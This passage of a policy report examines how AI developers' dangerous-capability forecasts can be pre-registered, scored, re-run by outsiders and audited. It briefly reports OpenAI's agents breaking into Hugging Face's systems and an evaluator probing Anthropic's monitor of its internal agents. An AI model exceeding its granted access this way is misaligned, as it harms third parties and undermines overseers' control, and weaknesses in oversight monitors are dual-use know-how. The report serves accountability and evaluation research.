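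The last row gives a missing test a score of 1, the worst possible under the Brier rule, so running the test never scores worse than skipping it. If a missing test counted as "not reached", a developer that had forecast 5% could get an excellent score by never testing. A developer that had forecast 95% could do the same if a missing test counted as "reached". Cancelling the forecast would let any developer avoid a result it expected to dislike by not testing. A company with enough money at stake might still skip the test and accept the bad score to avoid a bad result.

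The computing need not be very expensive. The specimen requires 400 attempts per harness, which would cost about $4,000 at the average price AISI reported for runs of this size and $24,000 at the highest. Eighteen person-weeks of engineering, plus writing 60 long tasks, would cost a good deal more.

### Keeping the tasks secret

Publishing a set of hacking tasks would ruin the test, because developers could train models on them. A developer can instead publish a hash of each task. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or find another file that matches it. On the day of the test, whoever holds the tasks hashes them again. If the new strings match the published ones, the tasks haven't changed since the hashes were published.

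If a file is short or predictable, the developer adds a long random string to it before hashing it, and later reveals the string along with the file. Without the string, anyone could discover a secret pass mark between 0 and 100 by hashing all 101 whole numbers and seeing which one matched.

Hashes can also protect results. *Gubernaut* (2026), a study of emotion-like controls for AI agents, hashed its transcripts. At unblinding, when the researchers learned the results, they confirmed that nobody had altered the transcripts since judging.

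But a hash doesn't stop the developer from training on tasks it holds itself. To prevent that, an outside group has to write the tasks and keep them in escrow until the test. The holder could be a government body such as AISI or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would need good security, and staff who could check before the test that the tasks work.

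The event, the forecast, the dates and the hashes can go on a public register that date-stamps each entry. There should be only one register, or a developer could deposit different versions in several and later point to the one that came true. Multiple records cause confusion even when no one plans to do this. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), a project that checked medical trials against their registrations, found a trial with three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

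### AI evaluations registered so far

There doesn't seem to be a public case of a developer registering a dangerous-capability test in anything like this detail. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues didn't require pre-registration and recommends that they start.

Thomas and colleagues registered an AI evaluation for a model that didn't exist yet. They wanted to prevent *p*-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. This is easy with a language model, since a researcher can reword the prompt and rerun it within minutes. They propose finalizing the whole experiment, depositing it, and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

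They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as AI-generated or not, though presumably none were. In the other, models picked the day with fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings. They counted a combination as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

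The plan was deposited on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, only one did so on Grok 4.20. Across 20 models, a false effect found on one model did not recur on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

Some of those effects may have been luck. If each diary answer were a coin toss, a model would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so 69% of such "hacks" would disappear on the next try even without the protocol, compared with the 73% observed. This hardly matters for a capability forecast, because a fixed test on a new model removes lucky results as well as engineered ones.

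A bigger difference is that Thomas and colleagues had no control over Grok 4.20. A developer forecasting its own next model may already be training it and have early scores. OpenAI may have been in that position when it made its biology forecast in June 2025. The template's first question is whether the researcher has already collected data, and a capability deposit should include the same question. Outsiders would mostly have to trust the developer's answer.

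Reporting standards have begun to cover registration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for describing AI tests, includes a question about whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before anyone built the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) worked with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies on *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities that goes further. Developers following it should report which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they had registered that interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party.

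In STREAM's sample text, an invented developer tells AISI and CAISI in advance that it will raise a model's risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold, such as the model beating the expert average on two or more benchmarks. A rule like this would be enough to settle a forecast. However, STREAM is a reporting standard, and read literally, it gives full credit to a developer that plainly states that it registered nothing.

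For full credit under STREAM, a report must also include something close to a capability forecast, namely a tentative prediction of when a model in the same family might reach a capability threshold or a similar decision point. A vague answer, such as whether the next release might be close, is acceptable. The standard calls for both this forecast and a registered reading of the results, but doesn't require the developer to connect them.

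### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers every large trial of a drug or supplement for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

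Every later trial had registered its main outcome before publication and none of the earlier ones had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials didn't face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of earlier trials. Industry involvement should have pushed results the other way. It is harder to rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help. The institute was also more directly involved in later trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change.

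Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials might have reported success, which is not far from the old rate.

Psychology shows a similar gap. A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews and accepts before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

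A later study suggests that registration alone does not explain the whole difference. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) left out registered reports and examined 193 studies whose researchers had only deposited a plan, matching each with an unregistered study on a related topic from the same year. The share of positive results was 69% with registration and 68% without.

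The two studies counted results differently, and researchers who choose to register may differ from those who don't, so neither figure isolates the effect of registering. Van den Akker and colleagues also found that registered studies were larger, with a median sample of 216, compared with 116 for unregistered ones. Larger samples would normally produce more positive results, but adjusting for sample size made no difference.

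The most likely explanation is that a registered report both fixes the analysis and commits the journal to publishing the result, whatever it is. An ordinary deposit only fixes the analysis, so a disappointing study can still go unpublished. For a capability forecast, this is an argument for the compulsory test date and the promise to publish by 31 July. Without them, a developer could register ten tests, publish only the four it liked, and still have followed its plan in each of those four.

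Registration also does little if nobody checks. In late 2015, Goldacre and colleagues spent six weeks comparing every trial in five leading medical journals with its original plan, and found discrepancies in 58 of 67. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without saying they were new. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58. The journals published 23, and two of the five rejected every letter.

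The project counted any openly declared change of outcome as correct. That rule already allowed for a fair objection from some editors, who said that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". A better objection is that a discrepancy needn't mean bias, and the team didn't assess whether the switches changed any conclusions. They cite an earlier review in which eight studies had looked at this, and switching had favoured significant results in about half the trials.

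Each trial took one to seven hours to check, which is a lot of work for a journal reader but very little for a body overseeing a handful of capability forecasts a year.

### When the test is faulty or out of date

A test locked in months ahead may turn out to contain errors, as even carefully made benchmarks can. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

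SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, had flawed checks that reject correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 correctly could therefore score as low as 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. These faults might have mattered more than programming ability in determining whether a forecast that a model would pass 90% came true.

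Tests also get too easy. Epoch AI declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score on the original problems was about 5%. Cyber tests can also become too easy, as Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench showed.

A saturated test can still settle a forecast. If the registered event is "averages 50% or more", a score of 100% settles it. There is a problem if everyone agrees that a model has passed but nobody believes that it has reached the threshold. In that case the pass mark was too low from the start, and the remedy is a harder test for the next forecast. Changing the current test would let the forecaster avoid a result it had agreed to accept.

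Faulty tasks need a repair procedure, and a deposit can include one. In the simplest case, where nobody has seen a score yet, the developer or the holder may amend anything, provided that the register shows the date, the reason and the old wording. If the amendment changes the odds, the developer may also restate its forecast, and both forecasts stay on the record. Such change logs are often missing today. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' frameworks had weakened between versions, and that without logs outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment.

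Amendments can become so numerous that the original plan means little. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how testing choices reorder AI models, logged 147 amendments. Its researchers disclosed each one that affected a hypothesis at the point where they used it, kept every negative result, and stopped and redid four defective launches. This openness is commendable, but few readers would work through 147 entries. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a writing system, was stricter and limited in advance how many times its researchers could change the system.

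A reserve set provides replacements for tasks that break. OpenAI left out the six CVE-Bench challenges that it couldn't run on GPT-5.3-Codex. In the specimen, the outside group writes 20 spare tasks along with the main 40, and the holder hashes all 60 on the same day in a random order. When a task breaks, the next spare on the list replaces it, so nobody can choose a convenient substitute.

A fault in the test is hardest to handle when reviewers find it after the model has been scored. Suppose the invented developer's model averages 46% on the 40 tasks, and reviewers then find that six of the tasks reject correct solutions. The model scored zero on all six, so removing them raises its average to 54%.

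| Version of the test | Average | Result | Brier score for the 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| As registered, 40 tasks | 46% | Not reached | 0.09 |
| Corrected, 34 tasks | 54% | Reached | 0.49 |

The developer should publish both versions. Often they will agree, and the fault won't affect the forecast. Van den Akker and colleagues dropped some hypotheses from their own study after registering, reported the comparison both ways and found almost identical results. When the versions disagree, as here, someone other than the developer has to decide which one counts.

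People also tend to look for faults where the result disappointed them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that models often failed, which helps to find checks that are too strict but can easily miss ones that are too lenient. Reviewers of a registered test should examine the tasks the model passed as carefully as those it failed, preferably without knowing which are which.

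The harness can also go out of date, because a better one may exist six months after a deposit. The specimen therefore lets the developer add up to two more harnesses before anyone opens the tasks, and counts the highest score. This makes "reached" a more likely result, which seems right for a test of danger. The limit of two stops the developer from trying harnesses until one passes.

New models are easier to accommodate. To include another model family, *Gubernaut* registered a further stage that could add results without editing the old ones. But once a developer's staff have read the transcripts, they know what the secret tasks are like, so the next model needs a fresh set.

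### Ways around a deposit

A developer can follow its deposit exactly and still influence the result through training. It can train the model on challenges similar to those it expects if it wants the result to be "reached", or delay that training if it wants "not reached". In the first case, the model will gain a real ability to do such tasks, but its score will overstate how well it handles unfamiliar targets.

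A fixed test date makes the second option easier. Under the specimen, a model that enters use on 2 June 2027 would not be tested. The holder could draw the date at random from a period of several months and tell the developer on the day, or the deposit could require a test every quarter. Either change would make it harder to arrange a training schedule around the test.

The developer can also register a test that is weak evidence of whether a model has reached the threshold. Suppose its next model has a 40% chance of passing a fair test and a 5% chance of passing a much more demanding one. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.24 on the fair test and about 0.05 on the demanding one. Choosing the demanding test breaks no rule, improves the expected score and makes costly safeguards less likely. The developer is steering the test, as in the earlier case, but it does so before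 the deposit.

Experts could judge which of the two tests was closer to the threshold, but they might well disagree. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failing a stand-in task is reassuring only if a model must be able to do that task to do the dangerous thing. A model that could cause the same harm another way might fail the test and still be dangerous. They think evaluators who know enough about how attackers work might be able to justify assuming that the task is necessary for misuse by people. They don't see how anyone could justify that assumption for AI systems acting on their own, because such systems may find routes that no human would think of.

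## Having someone else repeat the test

A deposit fixes the test in advance, but the developer still runs it. It could put little effort into elicitation, count a software crash as a failure by the model, or run the test twice and report the result it prefers. Outsiders can look for problems like these by checking the logs of what the model did during the developer's runs, re-running the test on the same version of the model, or building a different test of the same threshold.

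### What each kind of check can catch

In January 2026, Epoch AI repaired two faulty problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a grading error, so Epoch AI could regrade its stored answers. The other problem was misstated, so the stored answers were to the wrong question. Epoch AI had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two of them solved it.

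The same distinction applies to a developer's test:

| Possible error | Checking the logs | Re-running the test | Using a different test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong grading or a misreported score | Catches it | Catches it | May hint at it |
| A lucky run, or the best of several | Catches it only if the logs cover every run | Catches it, given enough attempts | May hint at it |
| Weak elicitation | Catches some of it, such as refusals, crashes and exhausted budgets | Catches it only if the outsider may improve the setup | Catches it if the outsider does better |
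| Faulty tasks | Sometimes catches them | Repeats them | Avoids them |
| Training on very similar tasks | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| A test much harder or easier than the threshold | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it |

A faithful re-run also repeats the test's mistakes. Anyone who re-ran FrontierMath before June 2026 would have used the 135 faulty problems that Epoch AI then corrected and the 12 it removed (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026).

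A different test can catch more kinds of error, but its result is harder to interpret. If the developer finds "not reached" and the outsider finds "reached", the developer may have run its test badly, or the two tests may measure different things. A re-run is therefore the better way to check whether the developer's announced result would hold up, while a different test gives more evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

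In some checks, the developer and an outside group share the work. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* uses 16 runs of ChatGPT agent that OpenAI conducted and Epoch AI graded. Outside grading prevents the developer from marking its own results generously, but OpenAI still chose the setup. None of these checks helps when a developer runs the test too late to meet its own deadline.

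### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement between a developer's result and an outsider's is over the score of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% in December 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI put models such as GPT-4 and Gemini below 2%. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own result for o3, which was about 10% according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3*.

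The gap is too large to be luck. With 180 problems in one run and 290 in the other, chance alone would typically produce a difference of three or four percentage points, and the actual difference was about 15. But Epoch AI had not repeated OpenAI's test. At least two things had changed, and two more may have:

- The model was different. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports.
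- The released o3 also had less computing available to it while answering than the December version.
- OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used a later set of 290.
- OpenAI may have had a more powerful harness.

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs, so it couldn't say how much each difference mattered. Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement of o3 included two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI's later result was close to the lower one. Most likely, both organisations reported real results, and OpenAI's headline figure came from a much more expensive setup.

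The same thing happened with a smaller model, o3-mini. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that it solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could run Python code, while it scored 11% in Epoch AI's harness. The second run couldn't explain the gap, but in this case Glazer had the model's written reasoning from the high-scoring run, which helped to explain it. The reasoning was extremely long, and the model caught its own errors fairly well.

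Suppose somebody had forecast a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would score at least 20% on FrontierMath by the end of April 2025. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.16 using OpenAI's figure but 0.36 using Epoch AI's figures, because Epoch AI's best result for any OpenAI model that month was between 15% and 19%. The question would have had only one answer if it had named the tester, the model version and the harness.

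### Outside tests of dangerous capabilities

There doesn't seem to be a case where an outsider repeated a developer's dangerous-capability test on the same model version and both results were published. Such comparisons may exist in private. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. OpenAI made that comparison itself, and outsiders learned only the conclusion.

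Outsiders more often run tests of their own, as SecureBio did for ChatGPT agent and AISI did for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

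AISI's test is useful evidence about cyber ability, but it would not settle a forecast about a developer's threshold. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks that an attacker had already entered. It couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended networks, because its simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The result also depends on which version the outsider tests. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On this simulation, GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview but not the later one.

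### When two results disagree

AISI's two counts for Mythos Preview, three completions in ten and six in ten, show how much disagreement to expect from chance. If the first were a developer's result and the second an outsider's re-run on the same version, the gap would not be good evidence that the developer had held the model back, because chance could explain it.

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts when the developer runs the test and six of ten when an outsider repeats it, the 95% intervals for its success rate are about 7% to 65% and about 26% to 88%, which overlap a great deal. If the true rate were 45%, two independent sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. With a pass mark of 50%, the developer would announce "not reached" and the outsider "reached", although both intervals include 50%.

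More attempts would help. Each side would need about 42 to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Counting the steps the model completed would also give more information than counting only complete successes, because it would distinguish an attempt that stopped at step 31 from one that stopped at step 3.

The two counts came from different versions. The newer version was probably stronger, since it was also the only one to complete AISI's other simulated network.

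Developers can fairly object that outsiders are often worse at getting a model to perform at its best, because they have less time and know less about its quirks. The FrontierMath results are consistent with this. Technical problems can also lower a score. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in a hurry in July 2025, connection errors affected eight of the 48 hardest problems, and Epoch AI's scoring rule generally counted such problems as wrong. The model scored 2%. If it had solved all eight, it would have scored about 19%.

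An outsider's result is stronger evidence when it is higher than the developer's, because poor elicitation can hide an ability but can't create one. If a developer reports "not reached" and a careful re-run with enough attempts finds "reached", the developer's result is probably wrong, unless the model had seen the answers. If the developer reports "reached" and the outsider finds "not reached", the outsider may have done a worse job of elicitation. Re-runs are therefore better at catching results that the developer understated, which is the more worrying error for most dangerous capabilities. They are less effective at catching a developer that overstates a success it wanted, such as building an automated researcher, unless the outsider can use the developer's own harness.

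### How often to re-run a test

Outsiders don't need to repeat every test to discourage interference. Let *a* be the chance that an outsider re-runs a given test, *d* the chance that the re-run exposes interference if there was any, and *L* what the developer then loses in fines, reputation and business. Let *G* be what the developer gains by influencing the result, after its other costs. A developer that interferes expects to lose *a* × *d* × *L*, so it does better to leave the test alone when

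*a* × *d* × *L* > *G*.

Dividing both sides by *d* × *L* gives the necessary audit rate, *a* > *G*/(*dL*). In the earlier example, a developer that had forecast 20% stood to gain $9 million from a "not reached" result. Suppose its other costs are negligible, a re-run has a 50% chance of exposing interference, and exposure would cost the developer $60 million. Then the audit rate must exceed 9/(0.5 × 60), or 30%.

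If exposure cost the company less than $18 million, even re-running every test would not be enough to deter it. Current fines are far below that. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Nearly all of the deterrent would have to come from damage to the company's reputation.

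The formula also assumes that re-runs never accuse an honest developer. Let *f* be the chance of a false accusation. An honest developer then expects to lose *a* × *f* × *L*, so the condition for honesty to pay becomes

*a* × (*d* − *f*) × *L* > *G*.

Suppose a developer is found guilty whenever the outsider gets at least three more successes than the developer in ten attempts. For a model with a true success rate of 45%, this would happen by chance about 13% of the time. The necessary audit rate rises from 30% to about 41%, and an honest developer would expect to lose about $3 million per test. It would be fairer to respond to a gap of this size by running more attempts, and to penalize only gaps that remain.

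The choice of which tests to repeat has to be random, and the developer should learn of it only after reporting its own result. Otherwise it could run those tests carefully and influence the results of the others. But a developer might make only a handful of threshold decisions in a year, so repeating 30% of the tests could mean repeating only one or two. Repeating them all would probably be simpler. For the example test in the previous section, the computing would cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Skilled evaluators are likely to be much scarcer than computing.

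### What access a re-runner needs

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues divide outside access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They define three levels. At Level 1, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its replies, and they get only basic information. Level 2 also lets them train the model further and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Level 3 gives them access to the model's internal workings and the developer's full internal reports.

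A re-runner's needs don't fall neatly into one level:

| What the re-runner needs | Reason | Lowest level that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| A version without refusal training, with safety filters off | Refusals can hide an ability | 1 |
| The model's written reasoning | It helps to tell refusal from inability | 1 |
| The settings for running the model | Different settings can change the score | 2 |
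| A detailed description of the developer's methods | The outsider has to follow them | 2 |
| The design of the harness | The harness can decide the result | 3 |
| Full internal reports and transcripts | The outsider can find where the two runs diverged | 3 |

So someone repeating the test needs fairly shallow access to the model and a lot of information about the test. They don't need the most sensitive items at Level 3, such as the model's internal calculations and the details of its training data. Charnock and colleagues allow a company to offer different levels for different parts.

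Whoever repeats the test also needs access to the same version of the model. After o3's release, no one could have repeated OpenAI's December 2024 test with the public model, because it was a different version. A developer could solve this by storing the tested version and its harness until the forecast is settled.

Outside evaluators have had too little time for much of this work. The EU Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. As of January 2026, no leading company appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days.

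Longer access can delay a release, which is a real drawback when competitors are releasing models every few weeks. The model may also change so much in the meantime that the evaluators test something the company never releases. But a forecast doesn't have to be settled before release. The developer could take precautions based on its own result, release the model, and have the test repeated afterwards. This would be acceptable for scoring the forecast, but it is a poor substitute for testing before release, because discovering a dangerous ability late can't undo harm that has already happened.

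Security is a more serious objection. A version of the model that never refuses could help a malicious evaluator plan an attack. Transcripts of biology tests may contain dangerous information, and evaluators who work for several companies could reveal one company's methods to another, even by accident. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. The harness and the transcripts are likely to be the hardest items to share for a re-run.

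One way to share them is to bring the evaluator to the developer. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a company's systems, staff and documents similar to that of an employee, usually while working in its offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe the first two:

- In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.
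- In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face. They spent six days on site. They couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Neither assessment repeated a capability test. But an embedded evaluator could run the developer's test on the developer's computers, using the developer's harness, without taking anything sensitive away. This would also address much of the complaint about poor elicitation. The evaluator could also ask the engineers which setups they had tried and discarded.

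The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. In the embedded-assessments paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access for evaluators and a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep control of the text. These proposals focus on how companies monitor and restrict their own AI agents and on whether models are aligned, so a company could follow all of them without anyone repeating the test behind a capability forecast.

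### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to agree with that developer. Financial ties can be awkward even without any sign of biased results, as they were with Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about it. But when xAI later paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4, Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found.

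The best evidence on whether payment matters comes from pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

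- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a negotiated fee from the factory.
- Independent engineers went back to some factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories under the new system responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those under the old system.

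These are large effects from a randomised experiment, so the old arrangement was clearly part of the problem. But the factories got all the changes as a package, so we can't work out from the main comparison how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements, which are a close equivalent of re-running a developer's test. Chimney soot readings are also easier to verify than a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. There is no evidence that AI evaluators misreport results on anything like this scale.

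A similar system for AI could collect fees from all the leading developers and pay evaluators from the pool. A random draw would decide who re-ran each test. The main difficulty is that only a few organisations can competently test a leading model for dangerous abilities, whereas Gujarat had a whole market of auditors. With three qualified evaluators and a handful of developers, each evaluator would soon be assigned the same companies again. Developers still couldn't pick a friendly evaluator or drop an unfriendly one.

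### What the rules require

The EU Code has the most detailed rules. Appendix 3.5 of the chapter that Future of Life Institute reproduces requires signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. Signatories appoint the evaluators and must give them adequate access, information and time. They may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' test runs without permission, which would help keep private test tasks secret.

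The first of two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially greater. This exemption is sensible for small updates, but the company makes the comparison itself, so weak elicitation could make a more dangerous model look similar to the old one and exempt it from the outside tests that might have revealed the difference.

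The second exemption applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few evaluators, companies may well need this exemption at times.

Appendix 3.5 does not require outside evaluators to repeat the company's own test, so an evaluator that ran only its own tests would still satisfy it. A re-run is possible, because the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible and evaluators should get test sets and past results where appropriate.

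The companies' own frameworks give them more discretion. Anthropic's policy provides for evaluation by external parties "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's framework uses the same phrase. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". None of these phrases commits a company to having any particular test repeated. Internal checks are often missing too. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies they assessed a score of zero for involving internal auditors.

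Illinois bill SB 315, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote it, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they have complied with that section of the bill.

Such an audit probably wouldn't include a re-run. The auditor would check that the company has a framework with the required contents and, presumably, records showing that it followed the framework. If the framework says that outsiders evaluate models "as appropriate", the auditor could confirm compliance without running any tests. The company also hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat used to do. If a developer wrote outside re-runs into its framework, the auditor could check whether they took place and what the results were.

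## Who declares that a threshold has been reached

Even if a developer deposits its test in advance and runs it faithfully, and an outsider repeats it and gets the same score, someone still has to decide whether that score means the model has reached the threshold. The wording of many thresholds leaves this open.

Even after a flawless trial, careful resolvers could disagree about whether a model gives novices "meaningful uplift", which means making them noticeably better able to do something dangerous. If 10% of unaided novices completed a laboratory task, compared with 20% of those using the model, the model would have doubled the success rate, but four in five of its users would still have failed. The result also depends on what the unaided group may use. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for help with biological weapons, it compared the model with the tools available in 2023.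 A comparison with last year's models would have shown less uplift.

"Twofold acceleration" is at least as hard to apply, even though it includes a number. A resolver needs a unit of AI progress, a normal rate for comparison, and evidence that AI caused the difference.

### Anthropic's decisions about AI research

Anthropic had to apply a threshold of this kind several times in 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, a model reached the threshold for AI research if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

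Anthropic's February risk report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the evidence. Opus 4.6 had outgrown most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR found several problems:

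- The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
- Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, but didn't follow up with the others.
- Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.
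- The survey's opening lines told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule the next safety level in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change an answer, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone.

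An outsider can agree with a company's conclusion but reject its reasoning. The forecast would resolve the same way as if the outsider had accepted both, but a resolver who relied on the company's reasoning would have been right partly by luck.

On 2 April Anthropic rewrote the threshold so that a model would reach it by meeting either of two conditions. The model had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or it had to dramatically accelerate AI progress through automation, for example by doubling it. Later that month, in a harder decision than the last, Anthropic determined that Mythos Preview met neither condition.

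Mythos Preview beat the top human performance marks on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so those tasks could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic therefore tried to measure the pace of progress directly. It combined scores from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into a single capability index. It then fitted one straight line to the index scores of its earlier models and another to those of its later models, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean that the index was rising twice as fast as before.

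The ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break between the lines. The range includes 2, and few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. Still, the model appeared to be above the previous trend. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a twofold acceleration:

- **Human research explained the gains it could identify.** Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models then available had given them no significant help.
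- **The slope looked backwards.** Any acceleration that went into building Mythos Preview came from earlier models. Its own effect would show up only in later ones.
- **Faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress.** Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as having no AI at all. But research also needs computing power, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled.
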